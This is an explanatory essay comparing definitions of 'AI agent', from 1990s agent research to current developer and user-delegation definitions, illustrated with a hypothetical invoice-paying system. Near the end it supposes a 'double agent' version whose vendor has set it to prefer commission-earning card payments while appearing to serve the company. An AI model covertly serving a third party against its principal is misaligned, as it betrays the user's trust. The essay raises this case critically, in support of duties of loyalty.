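# What Counts as an AI Agent: Developer, User and Purpose-Based Definitions

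## What "agent" meant before language models

In computing, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually with some independence and usually towards some goal. Most people who use the word would accept this definition, but it settles few actual cases because they disagree about how much independence is enough, whose goal it has to be, and whether "agent" describes how a system works or the job it does for somebody. Companies now sell many products as AI agents, so some people, such as buyers and lawyers drafting contracts, have to decide which products the word covers.

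Researchers were already arguing about what counts as an agent in the mid-1990s, when the programs in question sorted email and compressed files. Much of the vocabulary still comes from their definitions, some of which classify ordinary machines in odd ways.

### The invoice system

Suppose a company receives a few hundred invoices a month by email and wants software to pay the correct ones. A programmer could build it in at least three ways.

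Build A is a fixed script. At two o'clock every night it opens the mailbox, reads the supplier, order number and amount from set positions on a standard form, and compares them with the company's purchase orders. If the figures match, the script schedules a payment. If they don't, it moves the invoice to a folder for a clerk. Then it stops until the next night.

Build B runs the same steps in the same order, but a language model performs one of them. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In Build B, it reads the invoices that don't follow the standard form, such as a scanned letter or a paragraph in an email, and returns the three fields. The programmer fixed everything before and after that step. Engineers call a system with a fixed sequence a workflow.

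Build C has no fixed sequence of steps. Its operator gives a language model a list of tools and an instruction, roughly "pay this month's valid invoices and sort out the problems". A tool is a function outside the model that it can request. The tools here are searching the mailbox, looking up an order, emailing a supplier, scheduling a payment and asking the clerk. The model requests a tool, receives the result and repeats this until it writes a closing report instead of another request.

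A language model can't do this alone. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a bare model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, and that it can output a request to use a tool but can't run the tool. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the harness's tasks, which include constructing prompts, processing answers, calling external tools and keeping track of state. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the cycle in programs that search for proofs, where the model writes a tool call, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In build C, the model writes a line of text requesting a payment, and the harness contacts the bank.

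### Acting, and acting for someone

The word "agent" was ambiguous before programmers adopted it. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed ten definitions then in circulation and traced each to one or both of two common uses: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does for a homeowner.

Franklin and Graesser's clearest example of the second use came from an IBM white paper, in which an intelligent agent works "on behalf of a user or another program", with some independence and some knowledge of what the user wants. They asked, but didn't answer, whether "some" was loose enough to include a payroll program, or a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month.

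They then set the second use aside because anyone who acts in place of another also acts, so acting has to be defined first. The reasoning is sound, but they also drop permission from the discussion and never bring it back as a condition. Permission matters a good deal for the invoice system. All three builds spend the company's money under authority that somebody at the company gave, and the script needs that authority as much as the model does.

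### The classical definitions

The broadest and most famous definition from the 1990s comes from *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence. It defines an agent as anything "that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person's effectors are hands and legs, and a robot's are motors. A software agent's percepts and actions are both strings of bits. An agent's behaviour depends only on its percept sequence, which is everything it has perceived so far. A table that pairs each possible sequence with an action can therefore describe any agent, though for most agents the table would be infinitely long.

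Their deliberately simple examples include the square-root function on a calculator, an agent whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. A clock is a "degenerate" agent because its percept sequence is empty, so its hands move the same way whatever happens outside.

Autonomy is not part of this basic definition. Russell and Norvig treat it as a matter of degree and define it unusually, as the extent to which a system's own experience determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock manufacturer who knows in advance that the clock's owner will fly to Australia, and who builds in a mechanism to shift the hands six hours on the right day. The clock behaves well, but the intelligence seems to belong to the designer. In a footnote they mention a looser meaning that the word had acquired, something like freedom from immediate human control. Most other authors in this debate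 mean it in this looser sense.

Pattie Maes, a pioneer of agent research at MIT's Media Lab, added purpose to the definition. In her 1995 version, which Franklin and Graesser quote, autonomous agents inhabit a "complex dynamic environment", sense and act in it autonomously, and thereby achieve goals or tasks "for which they are designed". This presumably excludes the calculator, whose environment, a row of keys, is neither complex nor dynamic. But the goals can be entirely the designer's, as they are for a payroll program, and Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether Maes's wording excluded such a program.

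Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, separated a weak notion of agency from a strong one. The weak notion, which they thought fairly uncontentious, covers a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
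- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something there changes;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, beyond merely responding to events.

They suggested picturing a self-contained process on a Unix computer that has all four properties. The last two are in tension, as Wooldridge explains in *Intelligent Agents*, a later textbook chapter. Goal-directed software is easy to write, because any ordinary procedure has a goal, the condition its author wants to be true when it finishes. But the procedure works only if its starting assumptions hold while it runs, and running it makes sense only while the goal is still worth having. If a supplier withdraws an invoice one minute after build A has read the mailbox, the script pays it anyway. Software that only reacts is also easy to write, but Wooldridge considers it hard to build a system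 that sticks to its plan long enough to finish and drops the plan when it no longer makes sense.

In the same chapter, Wooldridge redefined the terms. He defined an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives, and he made reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability the marks of an *intelligent* agent. By these definitions, a thermostat is an agent but not an intelligent one, and the same is true of xbiff, a small Unix utility that monitors a user's incoming mail and changes an icon when there are unread messages.

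Under Wooldridge and Jennings's strong notion, an agent is a system that has the four properties and that people also describe or build in terms normally used for humans: knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that anything can be described this way. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current. But this description "does not buy us anything", since we understand the switch well enough without it. They conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs and desires. Build A fails this test because anyone who can read the script can predict what it will do line by line. Build C is a better candidate because its operators will probably find it easier to say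 that it "thinks the invoice is a duplicate" than to explain the arithmetic inside the model.

### The agent as a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent as the "learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The word "agent" means little more than "controller" here. In a footnote, Sutton and Barto explain that they chose "agent", "environment" and "action" over the engineering terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because more readers would understand them.

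Sutton and Barto also treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, the reward is always part of the environment, and a robot's motors usually are too, even though they are inside the robot. They add that one may draw the boundary in different places for different purposes.

A policy is a rule that fixes, for every situation, how likely each action is. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, took the final step and treated agent and policy as the same object. They start from a set A of at least two actions and a set O of at least one observation. A history is a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the observation that followed it, and H is the set of all histories. An agent is then any function

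λ : H → Δ(A)

where Δ(A) stands for the probability distributions over the actions. Given everything that has happened so far, λ returns the odds of each possible next action, and that is all there is to it. The function need not learn, and it contains no goal; the reward comes in separately, as part of the problem that a designer sets. Because O may have a single member, a device that receives the same signal for ever still qualifies, which readmits Russell and Norvig's clock.

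Abel and colleagues compare their definition to the "agent function" in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which distinguishes that function, an abstract mapping from percepts to actions, from the program that implements it. Very different programs can implement the same function. In a month when every supplier uses the standard form and nothing goes wrong, builds A, B and C could make exactly the same payments, and an auditor with only the payment record could not tell which build had made them. The builds differ in how they respond to histories that did not occur that month, such as one in which a supplier sends a letter instead of a form or disputes the amount.

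Not all practitioners treat an agent and its policy as the same thing. Hugging Face traces the current use of "agent" to reinforcement learning. It states that "A policy is not an agent", because it considers the policy to be the behaviour and the agent to be the whole system that behaves.

### Franklin and Graesser's test

None of this gave Franklin and Graesser a good reply when they told acquaintances that they worked on autonomous agents and heard that these sounded just like computer programs. They found the remark embarrassing and wanted a definition they could answer with.

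Franklin and Graesser argued that Russell and Norvig's definition could not distinguish agents from programs, because it leaves "environment", "sensing" and "acting" open. If a program's environment is whatever provides its input and receives its output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output as acting, then every program is an agent. To distinguish agents from programs, a definition has to restrict at least one of the three terms.

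Franklin and Graesser's argument works, but it is less damaging than it looks. Russell and Norvig had given a calculator function as an example of an agent, so they can hardly have thought their definition excluded ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser wanted to distinguish agents from ordinary programs, and they showed only that the definition is useless for that purpose.

Their own definition concerns *autonomous* agents and has five parts. First, the system is situated in an environment and is part of it. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on its surroundings. A robot whose only sensors are cameras, for example, stops being an agent in a room without light. Second, the system senses that environment and acts on it by itself, without anyone else having to feed it input or interpret and use its output. Third, it does so over time. A software agent, once started, typically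 runs until it stops itself. Fourth, it pursues its own agenda, which can come from goals that a designer built in as well as from drives that evolution gave to animals. Fifth, its actions can affect what it senses later.

The test cases show that the third and fifth parts of the definition largely determine what counts as an agent. Franklin and Graesser grant that a payroll program senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. They exclude it because its output would not normally change what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again." They reject a spell checker attached to a word processor for the same reasons, but thought that one that watched the user type and corrected mistakes on the fly "might well be an agent". Both spell checkers do the same job and may use the same dictionary, but the second keeps running,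 and the text it reads next includes its own corrections.

A thermostat meets every condition of Franklin and Graesser's definition. It continually senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, its set temperature serves as its agenda, and the heat it causes changes what it senses next. A bacterium also qualifies. Franklin and Graesser accepted these results, commenting, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes."

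Franklin and Graesser admitted that the resulting class was too large to be of much use and proposed dividing it by further properties. An agent might also communicate, learn, move between machines, or be "flexible", by which they meant that its actions are not scripted. Because flexibility only distinguishes one kind of agent from another, a program whose steps were all written out in advance could still count as an agent.

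Build A of the invoice system looks like the payroll program, since it starts at two, runs through its list and stops. It fails the test of continuing over time. It probably fails the feedback test too, though less clearly than Franklin and Graesser's "normally" suggests. The script moves doubtful invoices out of the mailbox, which changes what it finds there the next day. A programmer could rewrite it in an afternoon to watch the mailbox all day and handle each invoice on arrival. The rewritten script would be no more intelligent, but its claim to be an agent would be about as good as the thermostat's.

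Under this definition, build B is an agent if and only if build A is. Build B's language model can read messy letters that the script couldn't handle, but it neither keeps the system running nor lets the system's actions affect its later input. The definition doesn't require cleverness, though people who think of agents as the clever programs may find this result perverse.

Build C passes more comfortably. It emails a supplier about a missing order number and uses the reply to choose its next step, so its own action produces its next input. It runs until the model stops requesting tools. Its agenda comes from the operator, which the definition permits. The only doubtful point is how long it runs. If the whole batch takes forty seconds and the system then shuts down until next month, a strict reader could call that a coma too. The verdict also applies only to the model and harness together.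 The language model alone needs something else to supply its input and carry out its requests, and Franklin and Graesser's second condition rules out that kind of dependence.

So the 1996 test does put build C on one side and, more or less, builds A and B on the other. It separates them by persistence and feedback, and doesn't include the feature most engineers would point to today, which is that a model chooses the steps.

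### How seriously the authors took the line

None of these writers claimed to have found a natural boundary. Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and denied that it divides the world into agents and everything else. A later edition keeps that sentence and adds the example of a hand-held calculator. One could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the keys for two plus two are pressed, but that analysis "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator." On this view, one should ask whether it helps to treat the calculator as an agent, not whether it really is one.

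Franklin and Graesser quoted the earlier version of that remark with approval but still wrote their own definition, "knowing full well that it must fail around the edges". They thought only mathematical concepts have sharp edges. They also suspected that each definition they had collected, like their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind. The variety among the ten definitions supports this suspicion. One, from the developer of a toolkit for software agents, required agents to engage in dialogues and negotiate, which excludes nearly all standard programs. Another excluded all software by requiring action in the real world.

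Wooldridge and Jennings were unsure whether the disagreement over the term mattered. They reported the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question of what an agent is embarrasses people who build agents in the same way that the question of what intelligence is embarrasses people in AI. They reasoned that the disagreement might be harmless if researchers were producing useful applications, but feared that without some discussion "agent" could become a "noise" term that was open to misuse and confused the people who relied on it. Wooldridge later compared this danger to what had happened to "user friendly". In May 2026, thirty-one years after the first warning, Hugging Face published its glossary because researchers at a leading machine-learning conference could not agree on what a harness was, and remarked that many of the field's terms still had no universally accepted definition.

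## Developers' definitions: a model that uses tools in a loop

Engineers who build software on large language models (LLMs) mostly use "agent" for systems like build C. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, summarized their usage as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison, a programmer and blogger, had been collecting definitions, including 211 from an appeal on Twitter, and had hesitated to use the word because everyone seemed to mean something different by it.

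Developers need a name for systems like build C, whether or not they think a thermostat is an agent. In build C the model picks each step while the system is running, whereas most software follows an order that a programmer wrote down. This changes how a team tests the system, what each run costs, and how anyone finds out what went wrong.

### The loop

The mechanism is short enough to write out in full:

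```
run(goal, tools, max_turns):
    history = goal + descriptions of the tools
    repeat at most max_turns times:
        output = model(history)
        if output requests no tool:
            return output                    (the model has finished)
        result = execute the requested tool  (the harness does this)
        history = history + output + result
    return "turn limit reached"
```

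The history is the text that the model reads at each turn. It starts with the goal and the tool descriptions, and it grows with every request and result. The turn limit stops runs that would otherwise never end. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes such limits as common and says that agents are often simple to implement. Willison points out that the history also serves as short-term memory, since it holds every earlier step.

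Suppose a printing firm sends the company a letter asking for £1,240 "for the leaflets", with no order number, and the operator tells build C to deal with it. The run might go like this:

1. The model requests a mailbox search, and the harness returns the letter.
2. The model requests the firm's open orders. There are two, both for £1,240.
3. The model requests an email to the firm asking which order the letter refers to. The harness sends it, saves the history and waits. Two days later it adds the reply, which names order 5518.
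4. The model requests a payment against order 5518, and the harness returns the bank's confirmation.
5. The model writes a two-line report and requests nothing, so the run ends.

No programmer wrote that sequence. The model could have skipped the email if the letter had included an order number, and it might have asked the clerk if the firm had never replied.

Build B handles the same letter with one call to the model. The script opens the mailbox and passes the letter to the model, which returns a supplier, an amount and a blank where the order number should be. The script finds no match and moves the letter to the clerk's folder. The model's reading of the letter is fairly sophisticated, but the script controls what happens next.

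### What changes for the people who build it

Testing build B mostly means checking one step. A tester can collect two hundred awkward letters, write down the correct fields for each and count how often the model returns them. Build C is harder to test because the model may act differently from one run to the next. Given the printer's letter and two matching orders, it may email the firm on one run and guess which order to pay on another. If the guess is right, the payment looks the same as one the system had checked.

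LangChain, which makes tools for building these systems, therefore recommends in its 2024 post *What is an agent?* that developers run each test several times, because randomness compounds from step to step, and check the intermediate steps as well as the result. *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) gives LangChain's current advice, which includes "trajectory evals", tests of whether the system used the right tools in the right order. LangChain sells software for this kind of testing, but the printer's letter shows why someone would want to do it.

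Cost is less predictable too. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, and in a simple loop the model rereads the whole history at every turn. If the opening text has *p* tokens and each turn adds *k* more, then over *n* calls the model reads

*np* + *k* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 500 more per turn, the five calls for the printer's letter add up to 15,000 tokens, while a run of ten calls would add up to 42,500. Twice as many calls means nearly three times as much reading, and nobody knows the number of calls in advance. Anthropic's own figures from June 2025, which Willison reproduces, put agents at about four times the token use of chats, and systems of several agents at about fifteen times.

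Caching lowers the cost by letting a provider reuse work on text the model has already processed. But Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on 2026 monitoring data from over a thousand of the company's customers, found that only 28 percent of calls to models that support caching used it at all.

Errors also accumulate, as Anthropic warns. If every step succeeds 98 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the run, a five-step run succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a thirty-step run about 55 percent. These figures are too low for a system that can detect a failed step and try again, which is one advantage of a loop. The same calculation applies to long workflows, but their developers know the number of steps in advance.

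When build C does pay the wrong order, the code may contain no faulty line, so an engineer has to read the history of that run. Some evidence suggests that loops cause problems of their own. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, collected 1,575 agent projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and classified the difficulties that developers described in 8,710 discussions. Problems with ending a task, including endless loops, made up 25.6 percent, and problems with tools another 14 percent. Many of the other difficulties were more familiar, such as version conflicts, which occur in all software and affected over 23 percent of projects. The study supports the developers' case, but it had no comparison group of workflows, so it does not measure how much harder agents are to debug.

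### Where the definitions differ

Anthropic found that its customers used "agent" both for fully autonomous systems and for software that follows a prescribed sequence. It calls all of them "agentic systems" but distinguishes workflows from agents. In workflows, models and tools run through "predefined code paths", while in agents, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

A loop alone doesn't make a system an agent under Anthropic's definition. In one of the guide's workflows, one model call writes a draft and a second criticises it, repeatedly, as a literary translator and an editor might. The system loops, but a programmer fixed the order of the calls. Another workflow is harder to classify. A central model breaks a task into parts and hands them to other model calls, and the guide stresses that nobody defines the parts in advance. The only predefined thing about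 that path seems to be that the central model can only delegate and then combine the results.

LangChain defines an agent more broadly, as any system in which a language model decides the application's control flow (the order in which its steps run). In a fourth build, a model might read each email and send it to either a payment script or a query script. LangChain admitted in 2024 that a system this simple fits its definition but not most people's idea of an agent, and suggested that systems can be agents to different degrees. Anthropic calls the same design "routing" and classifies it as a workflow.

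LangChain's definition deliberately omits tools. In Sequoia Capital's interview *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, Chase describes tool use and memory as only "loosely associated" with agents. He defines an agent by whether the model decides the control flow. Ou keeps this definition and says a system becomes an agent when the model chooses the next step.

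Willison's definition adds tools, a loop and a goal. The goal matters less than it seems to, because Willison includes it mainly to show that the loop has a stopping condition. Willison considered writing "a goal set by a user" but decided against it because some systems now contain sub-agents, whose goals come from another model. In Build C, for example, the main model might start a second loop with the instruction "find out whether this printer has billed us twice". That loop would run and fail in the same ways as the first, so it makes little difference to an engineer who wrote the instruction.

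### What the companies write now

Anthropic's engineers have kept their definition fairly stable. One of them told a workshop in May 2025 that agents are "models using tools in a loop", and a later company guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, again contrasts predefined code paths with systems that keep dynamic control over their own decisions. The company's publicity uses the term more loosely. *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which draws on more than 500 technical leaders, counts a move to "multi-stage workflows" as progress with agents.

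Mistral, a French model developer, described agents in 2025 as autonomous systems that can plan, use tools and take actions to achieve specific goals. Willison paraphrased this as a set of instructions plus some tools running in a loop.

OpenAI has at least two definitions. In October 2025 it described an agent to the press as a system that works independently on behalf of the user. For programmers, OpenAI's *Agent definitions* describes a unit that "packages a model, instructions, and optional runtime behavior", with tools optional. One of its code samples defines an agent called "Calendar extractor" that has no tools. It receives a sentence about dinner on Friday and returns the event as structured data. The model in build B does almost exactly the same thing, so a programmer using OpenAI's kit could call that step an agent, while Anthropic would call the system around it a workflow.

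Weber's October 2026 survey, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, adopts this broader usage, defining an AI agent as any "prompt-and-response system component, with or without access to tools". Weber describes whole systems by their parts and so needs a word for such a component, and many programmers already use "agent". Under this definition, a buyer learns very little from a count of agents. Boris Mann, whom Willison quotes, compared the phrase "11 AI agents" to having eleven spreadsheets.

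Weber's scheme includes the developers' distinction under other names. Weber notes that some authors reserve "autonomous" for systems in which a model determines how many model calls a task takes. In a typical workflow, the process fixes that number in advance, while coding agents, which write and run software, have no fixed number. Weber also compared 22 systems and found that when vendors switched from calling their products "copilots" to calling them "agents", the design tended to change as well. The copilots carried out single steps that the user could check, while the agents planned several steps and showed the user only the outcome. Weber classified the systems alone, often from vendors' descriptions, and says the sample is illustrative. Still, the comparison suggests that vendors sometimes use "agent" in something close to the narrower sense that Weber's own definition drops.

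### Is tool use the test?

Suppose a model with no tools receives a hard scheduling puzzle and writes forty pages of reasoning, trying and abandoning approaches, before it answers. In one sense it chooses what to do next on every page, but the program around it only calls the model once, so there is no control flow to decide. The definitions from Anthropic, LangChain and Willison all exclude this model.

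The case gets harder if the harness feeds the text back to the model and has it choose each time whether to continue, check its work or stop. The model then decides which step the program runs next, so the system meets LangChain's definition. It still doesn't meet Willison's, because the model has no tools.

Anthropic says tools matter because their results supply "ground truth" from the environment at each step, which lets the model judge its progress. The puzzle-solver gets back only its own earlier text, so if it has misread the puzzle, no outside result will show the error. It also can't take a wrong action, such as paying the wrong supplier. It shares build C's token bill but lacks most of the other problems that make build C troublesome to run, so for engineering purposes it seems reasonable to leave the puzzle-solver out.

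This criterion is harder to apply when the model interacts with people, though. Build C asks the clerk questions through a tool. Without its other four tools, it would only question the clerk until it had what it needed, which a chatbot does without tools. Whether a question to a person counts as a tool call depends on how the developer wrote the harness.

Using a tool isn't enough to make a system an agent under the stricter definitions. Suppose a programmer changes build B so that the model, after reading a letter, must request exactly one order lookup, and the script does the rest. The model uses a tool but chooses only the search term, so the system is still a workflow by Anthropic's, LangChain's and Willison's definitions. In its guide, Anthropic assumes that every model call in its workflows can use tools, search and memory, so tool use can't distinguish agents from workflows there.

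Looser definitions do include it. In Tech Brew's early 2025 article *What is an AI agent?*, Babak Hodjat of the consulting firm Cognizant describes an agent as making "one or more calls to a set of tools". Datadog applies the word to any application that makes model calls and also uses multi-step control flow, tool execution or several service calls.

In some products, the model only appears to use tools. In the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation, ordinary software finds passages related to a user's question and pastes them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Weber points out that the model plays no part in the retrieval, though a user may think it searched the company's files.

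LangChain's definition probably applies if the model may decide whether to make a lookup. Willison's depends on whether the harness would run a second request if the model made one. The choice available to the model is what matters, even if it often chooses the obvious option. Build C, for example, will usually pay a clean invoice by the same steps as the fixed script.

Tool use is therefore necessary but not sufficient under Willison's definition, and neither necessary nor sufficient under LangChain's. The table applies five of the definitions to builds B and C and the email router.

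| Definition | What makes something an agent | Build B | Email router | Build C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Takes a prompt and returns a response | The model step is one | The model step is one | Yes |
| OpenAI, for programmers | Packages a model with instructions; tools optional | The model step can be one | The model step can be one | Yes |
| LangChain | A model decides the control flow | No | Yes | Yes |
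| Anthropic | A model directs its own process and tool use | No | No | Yes |
| Willison | A model runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal | No | No | Yes |

### What developers ship under the name

The best evidence on deployed systems comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. They let respondents use their own definitions, first asking how many systems each person worked on that they "would personally describe" as AI agents, agentic or assistants. The survey therefore shows which systems practitioners apply these words to.

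Much of it looks more like build B than build C. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a sequence of tasks they had set in advance. An insurance system, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one team let its system explore without such constraints, and it used a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems. Among the 60 survey respondents with deployed systems who answered the question, 68 percent said their system ran for at most ten steps before it needed human input, and 47 percent said fewer than five.

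These figures don't quite show that most "agents" are workflows in Anthropic's sense. In the insurance system, the model worked autonomously within each of the three tasks, so a system can be a workflow overall and still contain small loops. The step counts also don't show whether a model chooses its own steps, since one that has to ask the clerk after four steps may have chosen all four freely. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and they advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

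They say teams prefer fixed sequences for reliability, giving up some capability to get a system they can control. The companies with the narrower definitions also advise this. Anthropic tells developers to find the simplest solution possible, and Ou recommends an agent only when the control flow has to be decided at runtime. Many teams appear to have followed this advice while still calling their systems agents.

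Coding is the clearest exception. Weber (2026) found that the coding agents from four major providers all use a loop in which the model reasons, requests a tool, reads the result and hands some work to sub-agents, with no fixed number of model calls.

Later figures are harder to interpret. Datadog reports that 59 percent of requests to agentic applications made only one service call and 18 percent made three or more. Datadog takes this to mean that most agents are still built as a single unit. Such an agent could run its loop fifty times, because a service call is not a tool call.

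LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of more than 1,300 professionals at the start of 2026, found that 57 percent had agents in production. Ou cites a McKinsey survey from November 2025 in which 62 percent of respondents were experimenting with agents but no more than 10 percent had scaled them in any one business function. These results don't contradict each other, because the surveys asked different people different questions. But if LangChain's respondents used the word "agent" as freely as Pan and colleagues' respondents did, they counted many systems that LangChain's own definition would exclude.

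### Relabelled products

Calling a carefully built workflow an agent is a fairly mild stretch, but some vendors go further. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, used "agent washing" to describe rebranding assistants, chatbots and older automation software that lack substantial agentic capabilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". People often repeat this number, but Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it reached the figure or what a vendor had to show to count as real.

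People in the industry had noticed the same thing. Don Schuerman, chief technology officer of the software company Pegasystems, complained to Tech Brew that people were putting the name on "anything that's got an LLM somewhere inside it". The problem remained in November 2026, when *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) described a test meant to help marketers tell the two apart. The head of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, had endorsed the test.

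However, whether a product is mislabelled depends on the definition. A renamed chatbot that runs no tools fails Willison's test, but its vendor could point out that it meets the description in OpenAI's developer pages. Vendors also disagree about conditions that the engineering definitions don't include. Rijo found that the marketing company Klaviyo keeps human sign-off in its definition of an agent, while Amazon's guide excludes it. Anthropic's definition doesn't settle this disagreement, because its agents can pause for human feedback and still count as agents. Gartner's complaint is probably right about many products, but a buyer would learn more by asking who chooses the next step than by asking whether the product is a real agent.

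### Robots and game-playing systems

These definitions cover only systems built on language models, so they leave out most of what researchers used to call agents, such as a warehouse robot that steers by a learned policy or a program that learned Go by playing against itself. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in an artificial intelligence textbook that Willison quotes, count worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries as agents.

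The objection is that developers have described one way of building an agent and treated it as a definition. Suppose an engineer replaced the language model in build C with another kind of program that made the same requests in the same order. Read literally, Willison's definition would no longer count the system as an LLM agent, which is reasonable. LangChain's would no longer count it as an agent at all, even though the printer and the bank would receive the same requests as before.

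Willison replies that the definition is only for people who build with language models. It uses the term "LLM agent", and Willison warned from the start that people outside that field would mean other things by "agent". When restating the definition in March 2026, Willison again limited it to the field of large language models. Weber similarly concedes that "LLM agent" would be more precise than "AI agent", but writes that "AI agent" has become established.

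This reply works within the field, since developers can have their own word for a kind of machine. But people tend to drop the qualifier when they use the word outside the field. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that working agents were about a decade away, one day after Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern, while Willison meant a model that uses tools in a loop.

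Developers could drop the language model from the definition and keep the rest. An agent would then be any system in which a component chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until some condition is met, without following a sequence fixed by a programmer. The robot and the Go program would qualify, and so would a chess program from the 1980s, whose programmers wrote all its search rules but could not have said which move it would play. The definition would then have to specify how much the programmer must leave undecided, a question engineers can mostly avoid when they discuss only language models.

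## Users' definitions: a system that acts on someone's behalf

The finance manager who buys the invoice system will probably never look at its loop. She wants to hand over a job and find it done, as she would with a bookkeeper. To users like her, an agent is anything they can delegate to, however programmers built it. An estate agent is an agent in this sense, which Franklin and Graesser set aside. This definition requires a user, whom Willison's definition leaves out. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal.

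### From IBM to OpenAI

Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the KnowMeBots*, traces the idea of a system that acts on someone's behalf to a 1988 paper by the internet pioneers Bob Kahn and Vint Cerf. They imagined "Knowbots", programs that would move between computer systems "carrying out the wishes of the user", for instance by travelling to a distant database to search it.

By 1996 IBM had a definition for engineers in a technical paper, *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, with almost the same "on behalf of a user" wording that Franklin and Graesser quoted. IBM used "agency" to mean the autonomy and authority such software has, and described it as a scale. At the bottom, the software merely runs while its user does something else. Further up it represents the user, and at the top it interacts with other agents.

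IBM's example is a program that can fetch and file internet newsgroup articles while the user is asleep. Every half-hour, a timer triggers a rule to fetch new articles. If one is about Java security, another rule files it in a personal collection.

Croft (1997), in *Intelligent Software Agents*, defined an agent as one "that is authorized to act for another." Croft separated "delegacy", the discretionary authority to make decisions and commit resources for a client, from "competency", the ability to do the work.

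OpenAI's March 2025 announcement, *New tools for building agents*, describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". The company's press definition from that October is much the same. Like IBM's definition, OpenAI's wording includes independence and acting "on behalf of" users, but it doesn't require the software to have some knowledge of what the user wants.

Willison complained that this definition was much vaguer than "tools in a loop". That is a reasonable complaint from an engineer, who can't tell from the definition what to build or test. It would also fit a human travel agent equally well, and people who hold the delegation view like it for that breadth.

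OpenAI also uses "workflow" more broadly than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines a workflow as any sequence of steps that meets the user's goal. Conventional software helps users automate their workflows, while agents perform the same workflows for them.

OpenAI sometimes adds other criteria to delegation or leaves delegation out. OpenAI's *Agents*, a developer page with entries from 2026, keeps the phrase "on your behalf" but adds a language model, tools and guardrails to the definition. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* doesn't mention acting for anyone and describes a system that plans, decides and acts to achieve a goal within limits people set.

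### Capability and authority

A system can be good at doing things for people without having permission to do them. Whitt, a technology lawyer, therefore distinguishes "agenticity" from "agentiality". Agenticity, a term Whitt takes from a 2023 OpenAI white paper, is the degree to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments with little supervision. Agentiality is the degree to which it has legal, formal or ethical authority to represent its user.

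Build C could probably renegotiate a supplier's contract by email, since it can write the messages and read the replies. If the manager authorised it only to pay invoices, it has the agenticity for this job but lacks the agentiality. If the company gave build A written authority over its whole bank account, build A's agenticity would not change, because it would still be a script that compares three fields.

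Whitt argues that a true agent needs both capability and agentiality, a relationship with its user that the user has agreed to, and that the two should grow together. A more capable system needs a stronger relationship with its user, and it may do more as the user agrees more fully to its role. Whitt considers anything a system does "on behalf of" a person unwarranted if the system lacks enough agentiality.

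Whitt, following the security writer Bruce Schneier, warns of a "double agent", a system that appears to work for its user while serving somebody else. Suppose build C's vendor earns a commission on card payments and has set the system to prefer them. Every payment is correct, and the manager has signed the authorisation, but the system is working partly for the vendor. Whitt would impose duties of care and loyalty like those that bind a trustee. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) treat "whom does it serve?" as the essential question about any agent and point out that capability alone doesn't answer it.

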